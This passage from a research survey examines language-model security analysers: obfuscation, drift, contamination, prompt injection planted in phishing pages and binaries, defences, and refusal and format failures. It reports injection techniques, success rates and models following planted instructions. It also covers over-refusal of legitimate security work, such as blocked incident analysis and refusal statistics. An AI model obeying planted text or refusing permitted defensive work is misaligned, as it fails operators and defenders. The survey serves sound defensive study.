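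The experiment can't show how much of the fall came from the alterations, though. Unlike the ordinary test emails, the altered ones came from a different source than the training data. Ahmed and Pourmoafi had no unaltered harmless emails from the new source, so either detector might have flagged most harmless mail from that source even without the alterations. On unaltered synthetic phishing from the same 2023 project, both detectors missed slightly more than they did on the altered phishing.

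DistilBERT also differs from the analysers that companies now build on large models. It is much smaller, it learned the task from 50,000 labelled emails, and it returns a label without following instructions. No published test appears to compare an instruction-following model with a feature-based detector on the same misspelled or reworded emails, with an attacker who can query both.

### Brands that are not on the list

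Attackers can also evade phishing detectors by changing the target instead of the text. Many detectors identify the brand that a page imitates, look up that brand's real web addresses, and raise an alarm if the page is at a different address. A page that carries a bank's logo and asks for a password at an unrelated address is suspicious however its code is written. The attacker can't easily fix the mismatch, because that would require control of the bank's own address.

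This is less brittle than scoring page measurements, but early versions depended on a hand-compiled list of brands. A page imitating a regional bank that wasn't on the list would raise no alarm. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) describes how researchers moved from matching logos to using search engines, continuously updated reference collections and, more recently, language models.

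PhishLLM, which Liu, Lin and colleagues presented in 2024 in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, replaces the fixed list with a large language model whose training data covered a great many companies. The model identifies the brand from the page's content and gives the brand's usual web address. Because the model can make up an address, the system checks the answer with a search engine. It also uses the model to judge whether the page is trying to collect login details, so that it does not flag a news article about a bank as an imitation of the bank's site.

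KnowPhish, also from 2024, keeps a reference collection but builds it automatically, so it can cover far more brands than people could add by hand. Each entry links a brand's names, logos and addresses. A language model extracts the brand from a page's text, so the system can identify pages that show no logo. The system then compares the brand with the page's address, as before.

In both systems the language model supplies knowledge and reads the page, while much of the detection depends on a check against outside facts. That makes them hard to fool by rearranging a page's code, but they are limited by the facts they can look up. A very small or newly renamed company may be missing from the model's memory and hard to confirm by search. A fraudulent shop with an invented name imitates nobody, so there is no real address to compare it with. An attacker who causes the model to name the wrong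 brand, or none, also removes the basis for the comparison. These systems cost more to run than a classifier too, as *SpecularNet* points out.

### Code that looks different but does the same thing

Programs can change much more than emails without losing their function. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, can be modified to make its output hard to follow. Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on code altered by four such transformations. One adds branches that never execute. Another, control-flow flattening, replaces a function's visible structure with a loop that selects each next step. A third replaces simple operations with longer equivalents, and the fourth splits continuous stretches of code into pieces joined by jumps.

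Böke and Torka tested the detection of vulnerabilities, meaning programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit, although the paper's subtitle mentions malware detection. They used 40 C functions, half of them vulnerable, from Devign, a public research collection. They applied the transformations to the compiler's intermediate code, a low-level but readable form between source code and the finished program. They asked each model about each function three times and kept the majority answer.

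| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Vulnerable functions flagged, before and after | Safe functions flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 52.5% | 17, then 16 of 20 | 5, then 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.5% | 57.5% | 15, then 16 of 20 | 8, then 13 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 14, then 18 of 20 | 8, then 14 of 20 |

After obfuscation, GPT-4o performed close to chance. Böke and Torka write that obfuscation made the models miss more vulnerable functions, but by their own figures the three models together flagged more of them, 50 out of 60 instead of 46. The number of safe functions flagged doubled, from 21 to 42. The models seem to have treated confusing code as vulnerable.

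If that carries over to malware, obfuscation would do little to get a malicious file past a language-model analyser. The analyser would be less useful, though, because it would also raise false alarms on legitimate programs that developers obfuscate to prevent copying. An operator who loosened the rules to reduce those false alarms might let obfuscated malware through. The evidence is thin, since a single function accounts for five percentage points in any of these results, and vulnerable code isn't the same as malicious code. The three models are also well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026.

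Small details that never run can affect a model's answer. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that deleting the original comments from C and C++ code increased the number of vulnerable samples that Llama 3.1 8B detected from 1,552 to 1,685. The paper also covers attacks that use an automated search to choose misleading names for parts of a program. Running the model on several slightly randomised copies of the code cut their success rate by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

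Renaming variables reverses the usual contrast between the detectors. A compiler normally discards the names of a C function's internal variables, so changing them would not affect a classifier that measures the compiled program. It can affect a language model that reads the source code, because programmers choose names to convey meaning. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) separates changes to code layout from changes to how a program handles data and how it orders its steps. Renaming changes the layout and flattening changes how the steps are ordered, and a model that withstands one may not withstand the other.

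### Packing leaves nothing to interpret

Packing poses a simpler problem. A packed program contains a short unpacking routine and a block of compressed or encrypted data. When the file runs, the routine restores the original program in memory and starts it. Until then, the instructions that steal passwords or encrypt documents are present only as bytes that look random, as in the WannaCry file.

An evidence builder that inspects a packed file without running it will often find few readable strings and a short list of imported functions, most of which belong to the unpacking routine. The language model then receives accurate information about the wrapper but almost none about the contents, and better reasoning can't show what the file is for without that evidence. The model can tell that the file is packed, but many harmless programs are packed too, so it must either guess or answer "unknown".

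A feature-based detector lacks the same information. It still returns a score, and may have learned that certain packers or section layouts are more common in malware, which helps until criminals switch packers. The claim that language models judge meaning therefore applies only when an earlier step has exposed that meaning. A packed file must first be unpacked or run in a sandbox, and Böke and Torka note that some malware activates only under certain conditions to stay hidden in sandboxes too.

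### Later samples

In these studies, a language model's clearest advantage is in handling concept drift. Salman and Basta fine-tuned Mixtral and trained five conventional models on a widely used collection of text messages released in 2012. They then tested Mixtral on messages that included spam reported between 2020 and 2023.

| Model | Old spam caught | 2020–2023 spam caught | Harmless messages flagged in the newer test |
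|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.99% | 7.20% | 0.30% |
| Random forest | 99.87% | 15.20% | 0.20% |
| Boosted trees | 94.64% | 26.60% | 1.60% |
| LSTM neural network | 94.64% | 29.20% | 0.80% |
| Mixtral 8×7B, fine-tuned | not reported | 81.10% | 0.30% |

The fifth conventional model, another neural network, has the same figures as the LSTM in every column, which may be a copying error. Only a much larger error could close the gap with Mixtral, which caught nearly three times as much new spam as the best conventional model at a lower false positive rate. Adding five recent spam messages to Mixtral's prompt raised the share of new spam it caught to 92.8%, with 0.5% of harmless messages flagged. The conventional models received no new examples, so this last result isn't a like-for-like comparison, but it does show how easily an operator can update a language model.

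Android malware detection shows a similar pattern. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents judge an app from its behaviour while it runs, without any training on labelled apps. The baselines were trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, and the test covered each year from 2017 to 2021. The accuracy of one baseline, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% to 61.50% over that time. Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, and was 90.70% in 2021.

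Although Moirae's accuracy held steady, it missed a growing number of threats. It caught only about 77% of the malware in 2021, partly because some apps did not misbehave while the system was monitoring them. Harmless apps must have been the majority in the test, because an accuracy above 88.5% would have been impossible at that detection rate with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. As with Trident, some of Moirae's stability may come from the behavioural records it uses.

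How impressive a language model looks depends heavily on which trained detector it is compared with. *MARD* (2026), a study of another untrained system of language-model agents, includes results for several trained Android detectors on a public collection called CICMalDroid 2020. CL-Malware had an accuracy of 92.74%. DroidEvolver had 40.32%, and its figures imply that it flagged every harmless app in the set.

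### Had the models already seen the test?

Researchers who train a classifier can keep the test samples out of its training data, but researchers who use a commercial language model cannot. The model's developer trained it on a vast amount of public text, which may have included the benchmark, its correct labels, or articles about the same scam. The model may then appear to generalise when it is partly reproducing its training data, a problem called training-data contamination.

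Pretraining data could explain some of the resistance to drift. Mixtral came out in December 2023, after the newest test messages, and Salman and Basta's wider collection drew on Twitter posts and public scam-warning sites. Fine-tuning on messages from 2012 doesn't erase what the model learned about 2022 scams in pretraining, so Mixtral, unlike the conventional models, probably wasn't limited to old data. Apps from 2017 to 2021 raise the same doubt about Moirae, since security companies publish the names and detailed descriptions of Android malware.

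A model trained on text about last year's scams will catch more of them, which is an advantage for an operator. But a test of drift should measure how the model copes with scams that start after its training ends, and its results on older scams don't show that. The advantage could shrink as the model ages.

Contamination may also affect the tests on altered samples. The text-message collections, the phishing emails that Hasan and colleagues used and the Devign functions are public, and none of the three studies reports a check for contamination. A model trained on a message might recognise a misspelled copy. But simple memorisation of the labels seems unlikely to be the main explanation for the results, because Llama 2 13B had a zero-shot accuracy of 55.14% on the text messages and GPT-4o got 8 of the 40 unobfuscated Devign functions wrong.

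The remedy is to test on samples that first appeared after the model's training data ended. *LAMD* (2025), which applies GPT-4o-mini to Android apps, ordered the apps by the date they were submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal, then tested on later apps while keeping the real-world ratio of malicious to harmless ones. Splitting by date is not enough on its own, because a new app may belong to a malware family that analysts have been writing about for years.

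Joyce and colleagues tested feature-based detectors separately on files from families absent from the training data. There seems to be no equivalent test of a language-model analyser. One would be harder to build because researchers would have to establish that the model had never read a description of the family, as well as that it had never seen the file.

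## Can text planted in a sample change the model's verdict?

A language model uses the surrounding text to make sense of misspellings, but the attacker writes most of that text in a phishing email or malicious program. An attacker could therefore leave a password request undisguised and add a sentence that makes it look harmless. Researchers have tried this on web pages, emails, and Windows and Linux programs, with success rates from 0% to more than 97%. Much of that variation depends on whether the planted text gives the model an order or a false description.

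### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. The analyser's software builds this sequence by joining the operator's instructions, $I$, to the evidence from the sample, $E(x)$. The model generates its reply $y$ from the whole sequence:

$$y\sim p(\,\cdot\mid I\oplus E(x)),$$

where $\oplus$ means joining two texts end to end. In a feature-based detector the score is $f(\phi(x))$, and training has settled the scoring rule $f$ before the sample arrives, so the attacker can change only what goes into it. An analyser's criteria are partly in $I$, and the model interprets $I$ together with the attacker's text. Planted text can therefore affect how the model applies the criteria, as well as what it applies them to.

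Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over other text, and an analyser can mark where the sample begins and ends. Both measures help, but only as far as the model has learned to follow them. A conventional database can take a command and its data as separate inputs, so it never runs the data as a command. Language models in ordinary use have no equivalent separation between instructions and data.

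*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) dates the first prompt injections to September 2022, when the attacker was the person typing to the model. Indirect prompt injection followed in 2023 and made the user the victim. Security analysis is an extreme case because the analyser has to read material that often comes from an attacker.

### Orders and descriptions

A planted order, such as a command to label the sample safe, works only if the model treats text in the sample as having authority, and an operator can tell the model that it has none. A false claim of legitimacy only has to be believable, so telling the model to ignore instructions in the sample doesn't protect against one. The model can't ignore the text altogether, because it has to judge what the text suggests about the file. For example, the company name in a program's version details is useful evidence when it is genuine, but a forged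 one looks the same.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes two separate failures. A model can obey text from a program, or it can take that text as proof of something the text can't prove. Both can happen even when the evidence builder correctly copies text from the file.

To test whether models follow planted instructions, he built 20 small, harmless Linux programs and a second version of each with planted text. He gave them to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and recorded whether each model proposed the unsafe action that the text requested. The models did so in 35 of 40 cases, and never with the clean versions. Each model saw only 20 programs, so at least 15 of the 35 cases came from GPT-5.5. When the software marked the program's text as data and kept it separate from the analyst's instructions, the models still proposed the action in 15 cases. A check outside the model,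 which allowed only actions that the analyst had authorised, blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst.

How the planted text reached the model mattered a great deal. In a further test on 16 programs, the same two models worked from structured records produced by three standard tools for examining compiled programs. The planted orders reached the models in all 32 cases, but neither model ever proposed the unsafe action.

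False claims succeeded much more often in that setting. Each tool reported the same planted evidence in its own way, so a single source looked like three. Santos-Grueiro's first safeguard accepted a claim about the program if enough suitable records supported it, and it accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. When he gave the models one tool's output at a time, the safeguard never accepted it. A stricter safeguard grouped records from the same source before counting them. It rejected all 32 false claims and, in a matching test, accepted all 32 true ones. It could do this only because software outside the model had recorded where each piece of text came from.

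The programs were synthetic, and the models were describing them or choosing the next step, not deciding whether they were malware. The false claims also credited programs with abilities they lacked, which would tend to make a harmless program look worse. An attacker trying to get a malicious sample past the model would need claims that make it look safer.

### Phishing pages with planted text

Koide and colleagues built login pages imitating ten heavily targeted brands. They wrote 25 messages and placed each one in eight parts of each page, making 2,000 pages in total. The models received the page's HTML, a screenshot and the web address, which was a random string of letters ending in ".com".

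They tried two ordinary prompts before testing a defence. The plain prompt only asked whether the page was phishing and specified the reply format. The detailed prompt, taken from their earlier detector, also told the model what to inspect in the address, the appearance and the code. They then repeated the test on 25 real phishing pages that the scanning service urlscan.io had recorded on one day, each imitating a different brand. They planted three kinds of message in three parts of each page, one message per copy, making 225 altered pages. Before the attack, every model had flagged all 25 original pages as phishing under every prompt.

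| Model | Built pages, plain prompt | Built pages, detailed prompt | Real pages, plain prompt | Real pages, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 45.3% |

Because refusals and malformed replies count as successes here, the rates overstate how often planted text led the model to a wrong verdict. In several replies, the explanation listed signs of phishing but the verdict was unusable.

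The 25 messages included five false legitimacy claims, eight attempts to give the model a different role or looser standards, four refusal triggers, five demands for a different reply format, and three attempts to overload the model. False legitimacy claims were the most effective overall. With the plain prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of pages against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Based on the overall rates, the other messages must have averaged about 35% and 57%. Attempts to change the model's role were also effective.

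Planted text generally worked better in hidden parts of the page than in displayed parts. Success with displayed text depended on how well the model could read small or faint text in a screenshot, because a model that can read such text can also be misled by it. The choice of brand made little difference.

Koide and colleagues argue that the built pages gave a conservative result, since the brands are famous and a meaningless address is an obvious warning. But the built pages were harmless test pages with dummy links and scripts, so a claim that a page was only a demonstration fitted what the model could see. In one case GPT-5 partly based its "not phishing" verdict on the dummy elements and harmless links. This was wrong by the rules of the experiment, but not unreasonable. The real pages are better evidence because they came from actual phishing campaigns, and the attack still succeeded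 on them at least half the time with the plain prompt.

The real-page test used only false legitimacy claims, role changes and overloading, so its averages are not directly comparable with those for the built pages. It also used the same 25 pages nine times each, so its effective sample size is less than 225.

Putting text only in the web address was less effective. On 200 such pages, the attack success rate with the plain prompt was 20.0% for GPT-5, 33.5% for Grok 4 Fast and 22.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 flagged every page.

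Systems such as PhishLLM and KnowPhish use a model for smaller jobs such as identifying the brand. Koide and colleagues tested models on jobs of this kind, giving each one 40 screenshots containing planted text. GPT-5 returned an unusable or wrong brand for 12.5% of them, and the other models did so for 2.5% to 5%. When asked whether the page requested login details, GPT-5 failed on 20.0% and Llama 4 Maverick on 25.0%. Each screenshot accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the differences between models are rough. If planted text changes which outside facts a system looks up, checking the page against those facts doesn't help.

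### How much a defence removed

Koide and colleagues' defence, InjectDefuser, has three layers. The first changes the prompt by enclosing the page's content in markers with an unpredictable identifier, splitting the address into its parts, and telling the model to disregard the page's own instructions and claims such as "demo" or "research". The second looks up the brand's genuine web addresses in a list and adds them to the prompt. The third checks the reply's format, repairs small errors and treats large ones as a possible sign of manipulation.

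| Model | Attack success, built pages | Attack success, real pages | Harmless sites flagged, plain prompt | Harmless sites flagged, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 26.1% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.7% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

Every model did better with the defence, but only GPT-5 became hard to fool. It failed on 5 of the 2,000 built pages and about 20 of the 225 real ones (about 9%). The choice of messages can't explain that difference, because even if all five failures on built pages had come from the three kinds of message used on real pages, the failure rate for those messages would have been about 0.4%. Real phishing pages were probably harder to judge because they had their own text and addresses that were less obviously fake.

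Gemma 3 also improved, but it began to flag a quarter of the 250 ordinary websites in the false positive test. Some of its resistance may come from being more likely to call any page phishing. Llama 4 Maverick's false positive rate stayed low, but it still missed about half of the attacked real pages.

Koide and colleagues tested InjectDefuser's three layers together, so the results don't show what each one contributed. Some of GPT-5's gain probably came from the prompt, since the detailed prompt alone cut its failure rate on built pages from 39.9% to 10.1%. Checking the reply's format can't correct a well-formed reply that calls a phishing page safe. The layers may also have interfered with one another or with the model's default behaviour. When the planted text was only in the web address, Grok 4 Fast failed on 2.0% of pages with the detailed prompt and 8.0% with InjectDefuser.

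The false positive test probably underestimates how often InjectDefuser would flag harmless pages that look like phishing. Companies that teach staff to recognise phishing put up imitation login pages, and InjectDefuser tells the model to disregard notices on them that truthfully explain their purpose. The 250 harmless sites in the test were ordinary, little-visited websites, so the results provide little evidence about pages that look unusual for legitimate reasons.

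### A false description of a malicious file

Choi and colleagues compared planted orders with planted descriptions on the same files and the same model. The orders changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 "malicious" verdicts on Windows files to "benign". A false claim that the file was legitimate changed 30 of them to "benign" and one to an intermediate label. The files' suspicious imports were still in the evidence, but the model accepted the planted explanation for them.

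That is a large difference, but the orders were explicit ones that developers have trained models to resist. Koide and colleagues had more success with messages that changed the model's role, so the result doesn't mean that every instruction fails. Choi and colleagues report only that no file became "benign" under the planted orders, so smaller downgrades may have occurred.

They then gave the version with the claim to two other models, and made a similar change to 40 malicious Linux files.

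| Files and model | Judged benign | Any downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| Windows, GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Windows, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Linux, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Linux, GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Linux, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The Windows downgrades for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are measured against Gemini's original verdicts rather than their own, which probably exaggerates the effect on both. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files "suspicious" both before and after the attack. If all nine were among the 35, the attack lowered at most 16 of its verdicts, rather than 25.

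Even when the label stayed the same, the model's stated confidence sometimes fell. GPT-5.5 Pro's confidence dropped by about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale for the ten files it still called malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7's dropped by about 0.02 for 20 such files. A model's stated confidence isn't a reliable measure of its uncertainty, but a pipeline that uses it to rank alerts would put those files lower in the queue.

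Claude's explanations suggest why the claim did not get a benign verdict. The model often treated the claim as suspicious in itself, on the grounds that genuine products rarely contain text excusing their own behaviour to people who examine them. It also compared the claim with the functions the program imported.

Choi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on Linux to the files, most of which resembled botnet malware for small connected devices. The false claim explained these files less well than it explained the Windows samples. The Windows results also varied with the claim used, as three simpler versions, each asserting a different kind of legitimacy, changed 14, 18 and 29 of the 35 Gemini verdicts to "benign". An operator who tests an analyser against only one planted claim could therefore greatly misjudge its robustness.

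They also tested a defence prompt on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It told the model that the attacker controls a file's strings, section names and metadata, and that it should check any claims a file contains about itself. With the prompt, the attack still changed 15 of 35 correct verdicts (42.9%) to benign, down from 29. Downgrades of any kind fell from 31 to 22. No file did worse with the prompt, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance.

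The test sets contained only malicious files, so they cannot show how many harmless programs the defence prompt would cause Gemini to flag. These could include genuine security products, which often monitor other programs in ways that resemble malware. Some of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to flag any file, as with Gemma 3 under InjectDefuser.

Choi and colleagues recommend having the evidence builder check claims before the model sees them, but they did not build or test this. A Windows program can carry a digital signature, which is cryptographic evidence of who published it. Software can verify the signature and report to the model whether it matches the company named in the file's text. This would be more robust than asking the model to be sceptical, because an attacker can write any company name into a file but can't easily produce that company's signature. Plenty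 of harmless software is unsigned, though, so a missing signature would only leave the claim unconfirmed.

### When planted text backfires

Other tests found much smaller effects, and in some of them the planted text seems to have helped the detector.

Hasan and colleagues added six kinds of planted text to their 189 rewritten phishing emails, for 1,134 test cases. Most of the additions were one-line claims that the email was safe or instructions to say so. With planted text, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9% of the emails, Grok-3 1.6% and GPT-4o 1.1%. Without it, Claude had missed 12.7%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Grok-3 none. If the rest of the test was unchanged, the planted text made Claude and GPT-4o better at catching phishing and Grok-3 slightly worse.

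In a separate test, they added one planted instruction to 1,000 phishing emails that they had not rewritten. Grok-3 missed 12.3%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. They give no miss rate for the same emails without the instruction, so it is hard to say how many misses it caused. In a related test on 2,000 emails, half of them harmless, Grok-3 was wrong about 12% of the time with nothing planted, although some of those errors were false alarms.

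These rates are far below those Koide and colleagues reported, partly because Hasan and colleagues discarded unusable replies instead of counting them as successful attacks. The planted text was also different. A line insisting that an email is safe is easy to recognise as manipulation and does not explain the email's contents.

Choi's work on *MARS* includes a newer test, run in August 2026 or later on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.2. Choi also led the *ALIBI* study, so this isn't an independent check on it. He altered the evidence that the builder had extracted from 182 programs, about half of them malicious, and left the programs unchanged. He counted a malicious program as caught if the model called it suspicious or malicious.

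When the models gave a label directly, instruction-like text in the evidence raised the share of malware they caught by 3.0 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 6.6, so the true effect could be zero. Benign-looking material lowered the share by 4.4 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 8.1. Choi and colleagues also found that misleading evidence had more effect than instruction-like text, but the effects here were much smaller. This may be partly because the benign-looking material was the same kind for every file and the evidence included verified signature information.

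Choi's other method, which scores the model's separate claims, gave a less reassuring result. With instruction-like text in the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped raising an alarm on 28 of the 44 malicious files it had previously caught. Gemma 4 31B lost 5 of 75 and GLM-5.2 lost none of 64. Averaged over the three models, new alarms on other files nearly cancelled the losses, but an operator using only Gemini would not benefit from the other models' alarms. Some of Gemini's 28 would probably have changed anyway, because with this method it gave the same alarm decision in all ten runs on only 20 of 30 unaltered Windows programs.

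Choi also tested a set of fixed rules without a language model. None of the planted text changed their verdicts, because the rules could not interpret it as an order or an excuse. But they caught only 34.1% of the malware, so their resistance to planted text is of little use by itself.

### False claims compared with good words

Adding innocent words to spam resembles planting a false claim in malware, because in both cases the attacker leaves the malicious part alone and adds harmless material that the detector treats as a sign of safety. Clumsy additions can backfire. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam to the filters Lowd and Meek tested, and blunt instructions planted in phishing emails seem to have made them easier to catch.

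Adding innocent words to a message doesn't change the weights a word-weight filter gives the suspicious ones, so a message with more suspicious words needs more innocent words to offset them. The earlier example needed nine, and a message with twice its score would need 17. With a language model, a false legitimacy claim can change what the suspicious evidence means. If the model accepts that a program is a legitimate tool of a certain type, the imported functions that counted against it become expected. The attacker doesn't need a longer claim for a file with more suspicious functions, as long as the claim covers them all.

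As a rough analogy, an analyser behaves like a word-weight filter whose weights are not fixed:

$$S=b+\sum_i w_i(c)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ records whether a word or other clue is present and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i(c)$ of each clue depends on the context $c$, and the attacker can write part of $c$. Context is also why the model can tell a news story about a bank from an imitation of the bank's website, so an operator can't remove this dependence without losing much of the reason for using a language model.

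The two attacks also require different knowledge. To find good words efficiently, an attacker needs queries or a good guess about the filter's training mail. A false claim is ordinary prose, and its author can judge how plausible it sounds without knowing anything about the model's weights. But a claim that sounds plausible to a person may not work on every model, since the same planted claim had very different effects on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

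Retraining and monotone scoring both helped feature-based detectors resist added content, but neither is easy to apply to language models. An operator who uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it, and no prompt gives a guarantee like the monotone detector's. The operator does have one advantage over someone running a spam filter, because software can sometimes check whether a planted claim is true.

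Most of these attackers fixed their text in advance and had one attempt per sample. They resemble Lowd and Meek's spammer who could not query the filter and needed far more words than one who could. Planted text may also become more effective with feedback. Santos-Grueiro cites work by Crawford and colleagues in which an automated search chose text that misled a model examining compiled programs. In a follow-up, attacks designed to evade a classifier that detects such text succeeded in 13 of 20 cases.

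### Do the results hold for newer models?

Koide and colleagues' strongest model was the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 30 out of 35 of Choi and colleagues' false claims. Developers have released several generations of models since. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never judged a malicious file benign in the *ALIBI* test, so Gemini's result is not a good estimate of the rate for current models.

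But a model's release date doesn't fully explain the improvement. Choi and colleagues tested one model from each developer, so their results can't separate the effect of a newer model from that of its developer's training. Santos-Grueiro found that an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 still followed planted instructions in most cases when his software mixed program text into the prompt. In Koide and colleagues' test, a better prompt alone cut GPT-5's failure rate by three quarters. A newer model in a carelessly built analyser could easily do worse than an older model in a carefully built one.

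The most recent evidence covers a related task. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures how well models, including Claude Opus 5.5, detect prompt injections in web pages. Opus 5.5 flagged between 3.77% and 4.84% of harmless pages, the lowest rate among the leading models tested, and had F1 scores between 84.44 and 86.50 out of 100. If half of the test pages contained an injection, those scores imply that it caught a little under 80% of them. Its errors would be more serious in a phishing detector than in a browser assistant, because phishing pages are rare and false alarms on ordinary pages add up quickly.

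*BrowseSafe++* also compares recognising an injection with resisting it. Fifteen models carried out tasks on pages that contained injections and were separately asked whether the same pages contained an attack. In 74.15% of the cases where a model had followed an injection, it flagged that injection when asked directly. A model's ability to recognise an attack is therefore weak evidence that its verdict will withstand one. An operator might do better to ask about planted text in a separate request, before or alongside the request for a verdict, though false alarms could then come from either request.

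## What happens when the model refuses, breaks format or is given too much to read?

Unlike a classifier, a language model may refuse to answer, or write several paragraphs without giving a label. It may also label a file "benign" after reading only a tenth of it. Software can detect a refusal by checking the reply, but that "benign" label looks the same as one based on the whole file.

### What a missing verdict turns into

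A system fails open if it lets things through when one of its parts breaks, and fails closed if it blocks them. A pipeline that raises an alarm only when the model answers "malicious" fails open, even if nobody chose that behaviour.

Suppose an analyser returns no verdict on a share $m$ of malicious files and a share $h$ of harmless ones. Of the files it judges, it flags a share $d$ of the malicious ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones.

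| Pipeline | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fails open | $(1-m)d$ | $(1-h)f$ |
| Fails closed | $m+(1-m)d$ | $h+(1-h)f$ |

An attacker who can make the model refuse pushes $m$ towards 1 for their own files. A pipeline that fails open then catches almost none of them, however accurate the model is when it answers. Failing closed stops this attack, but it also flags every harmless file that gets no verdict. In Saul and colleagues' test, the provider's filter blocked 0.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies about malware. If it blocked reports on harmless files equally often, failing closed would add 594 false alarms for every 99,000 harmless files, six times the total from a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate. The filter probably blocks harmless reports less often, since they contain less alarming material, but nobody appears to have published that rate.

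### Refusals during legitimate security work

A refusal can come from the model itself, which has learned in training to decline certain requests, or from a separate filter that checks the request and the reply. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, explains that when such a filter fires, it replaces the reply, even if the model has already begun to list what is wrong with the file. Using a more capable model does not prevent this. Criminals have already planted refusal triggers in malware to exploit this behaviour, but security work can set off the same rules without a planted trigger, because the material under analysis is an attack.

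In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used language models to reconstruct an intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

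*The safety penalty* (August 2026), by Cisco's security research group Cisco Talos, takes its title from the time defenders lose when safety rules get in the way of their work. It advises operators to measure how often their own models refuse, but gives no refusal rate. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter*, from the same month, gives some figures from a test in which models had to decide whether 80,054 log records from a company network were real or synthetic. The group left Anthropic's Fable out of the main test because safeguards blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting, although its account was in a programme that relaxes Anthropic's safeguards for verified security professionals. OpenAI runs a similar programme, according to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology reseller WWT.

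Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often at higher reasoning settings, with no refusals at the two lowest settings and one, four and five at the three highest. These are small counts from a log-review task, so they don't give a refusal rate for malware verdicts.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, while defending computer networks in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. They refused none of the requests about log analysis. The newer models blocked that task for Hugging Face, so refusals may depend more on what a log contains than on the type of task.

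Requests in which students said they had permission were refused more often (21.8%) than the rest (11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements and asked again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Stating in the prompt that the analyser has permission to examine malware could therefore make refusals more likely, at least with models of that generation.

The true refusal rates are probably lower. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and in a check of 200 replies this method found refusals in 50%, while human raters found them in 35%. Vague or evasive answers also counted as refusals. The students were asking for help in a chat, which differs from a program submitting a file and asking for a label.

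### Replies that software cannot read

In Cisco Talos's log-review test, almost every reply in the wrong format came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made no such errors at the low and medium reasoning settings, but 10 of 27 attempts at the high setting and 15 of 29 at the maximum were invalid. Talos allowed a few retries, and some succeeded, but the high setting still completed only two of five planned rounds, each of which needed four valid reports, and the maximum setting completed none. An operator who raises the reasoning setting for accuracy may therefore get fewer verdicts.

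The effect of a malformed reply depends on the code that parses it. A program that searches for the word "malicious" would treat "I can't help with malicious code" as an alarm. One that looks for a numerical score and finds none may record a zero, which means harmless. Strict checks, like the one in Koide and colleagues' phishing defence, avoid both errors by accepting only a label from a fixed list or a number in a fixed range. The model may still fail to answer, but the pipeline can detect that the verdict is missing and retry the request or send it elsewhere.

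### Files that don't fit

A context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take in at once, often between 200,000 and a million. Obfuscated code fills it quickly because tokenizers need more tokens for random-looking text. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) note that "Hello World" takes two tokens, while a machine-generated seven-character variable name takes six. A standard obfuscation tool expanded a one-line program from 6 tokens to 790. When a file is too long, the analyser has to skip it, cut it short, or split it across several requests.

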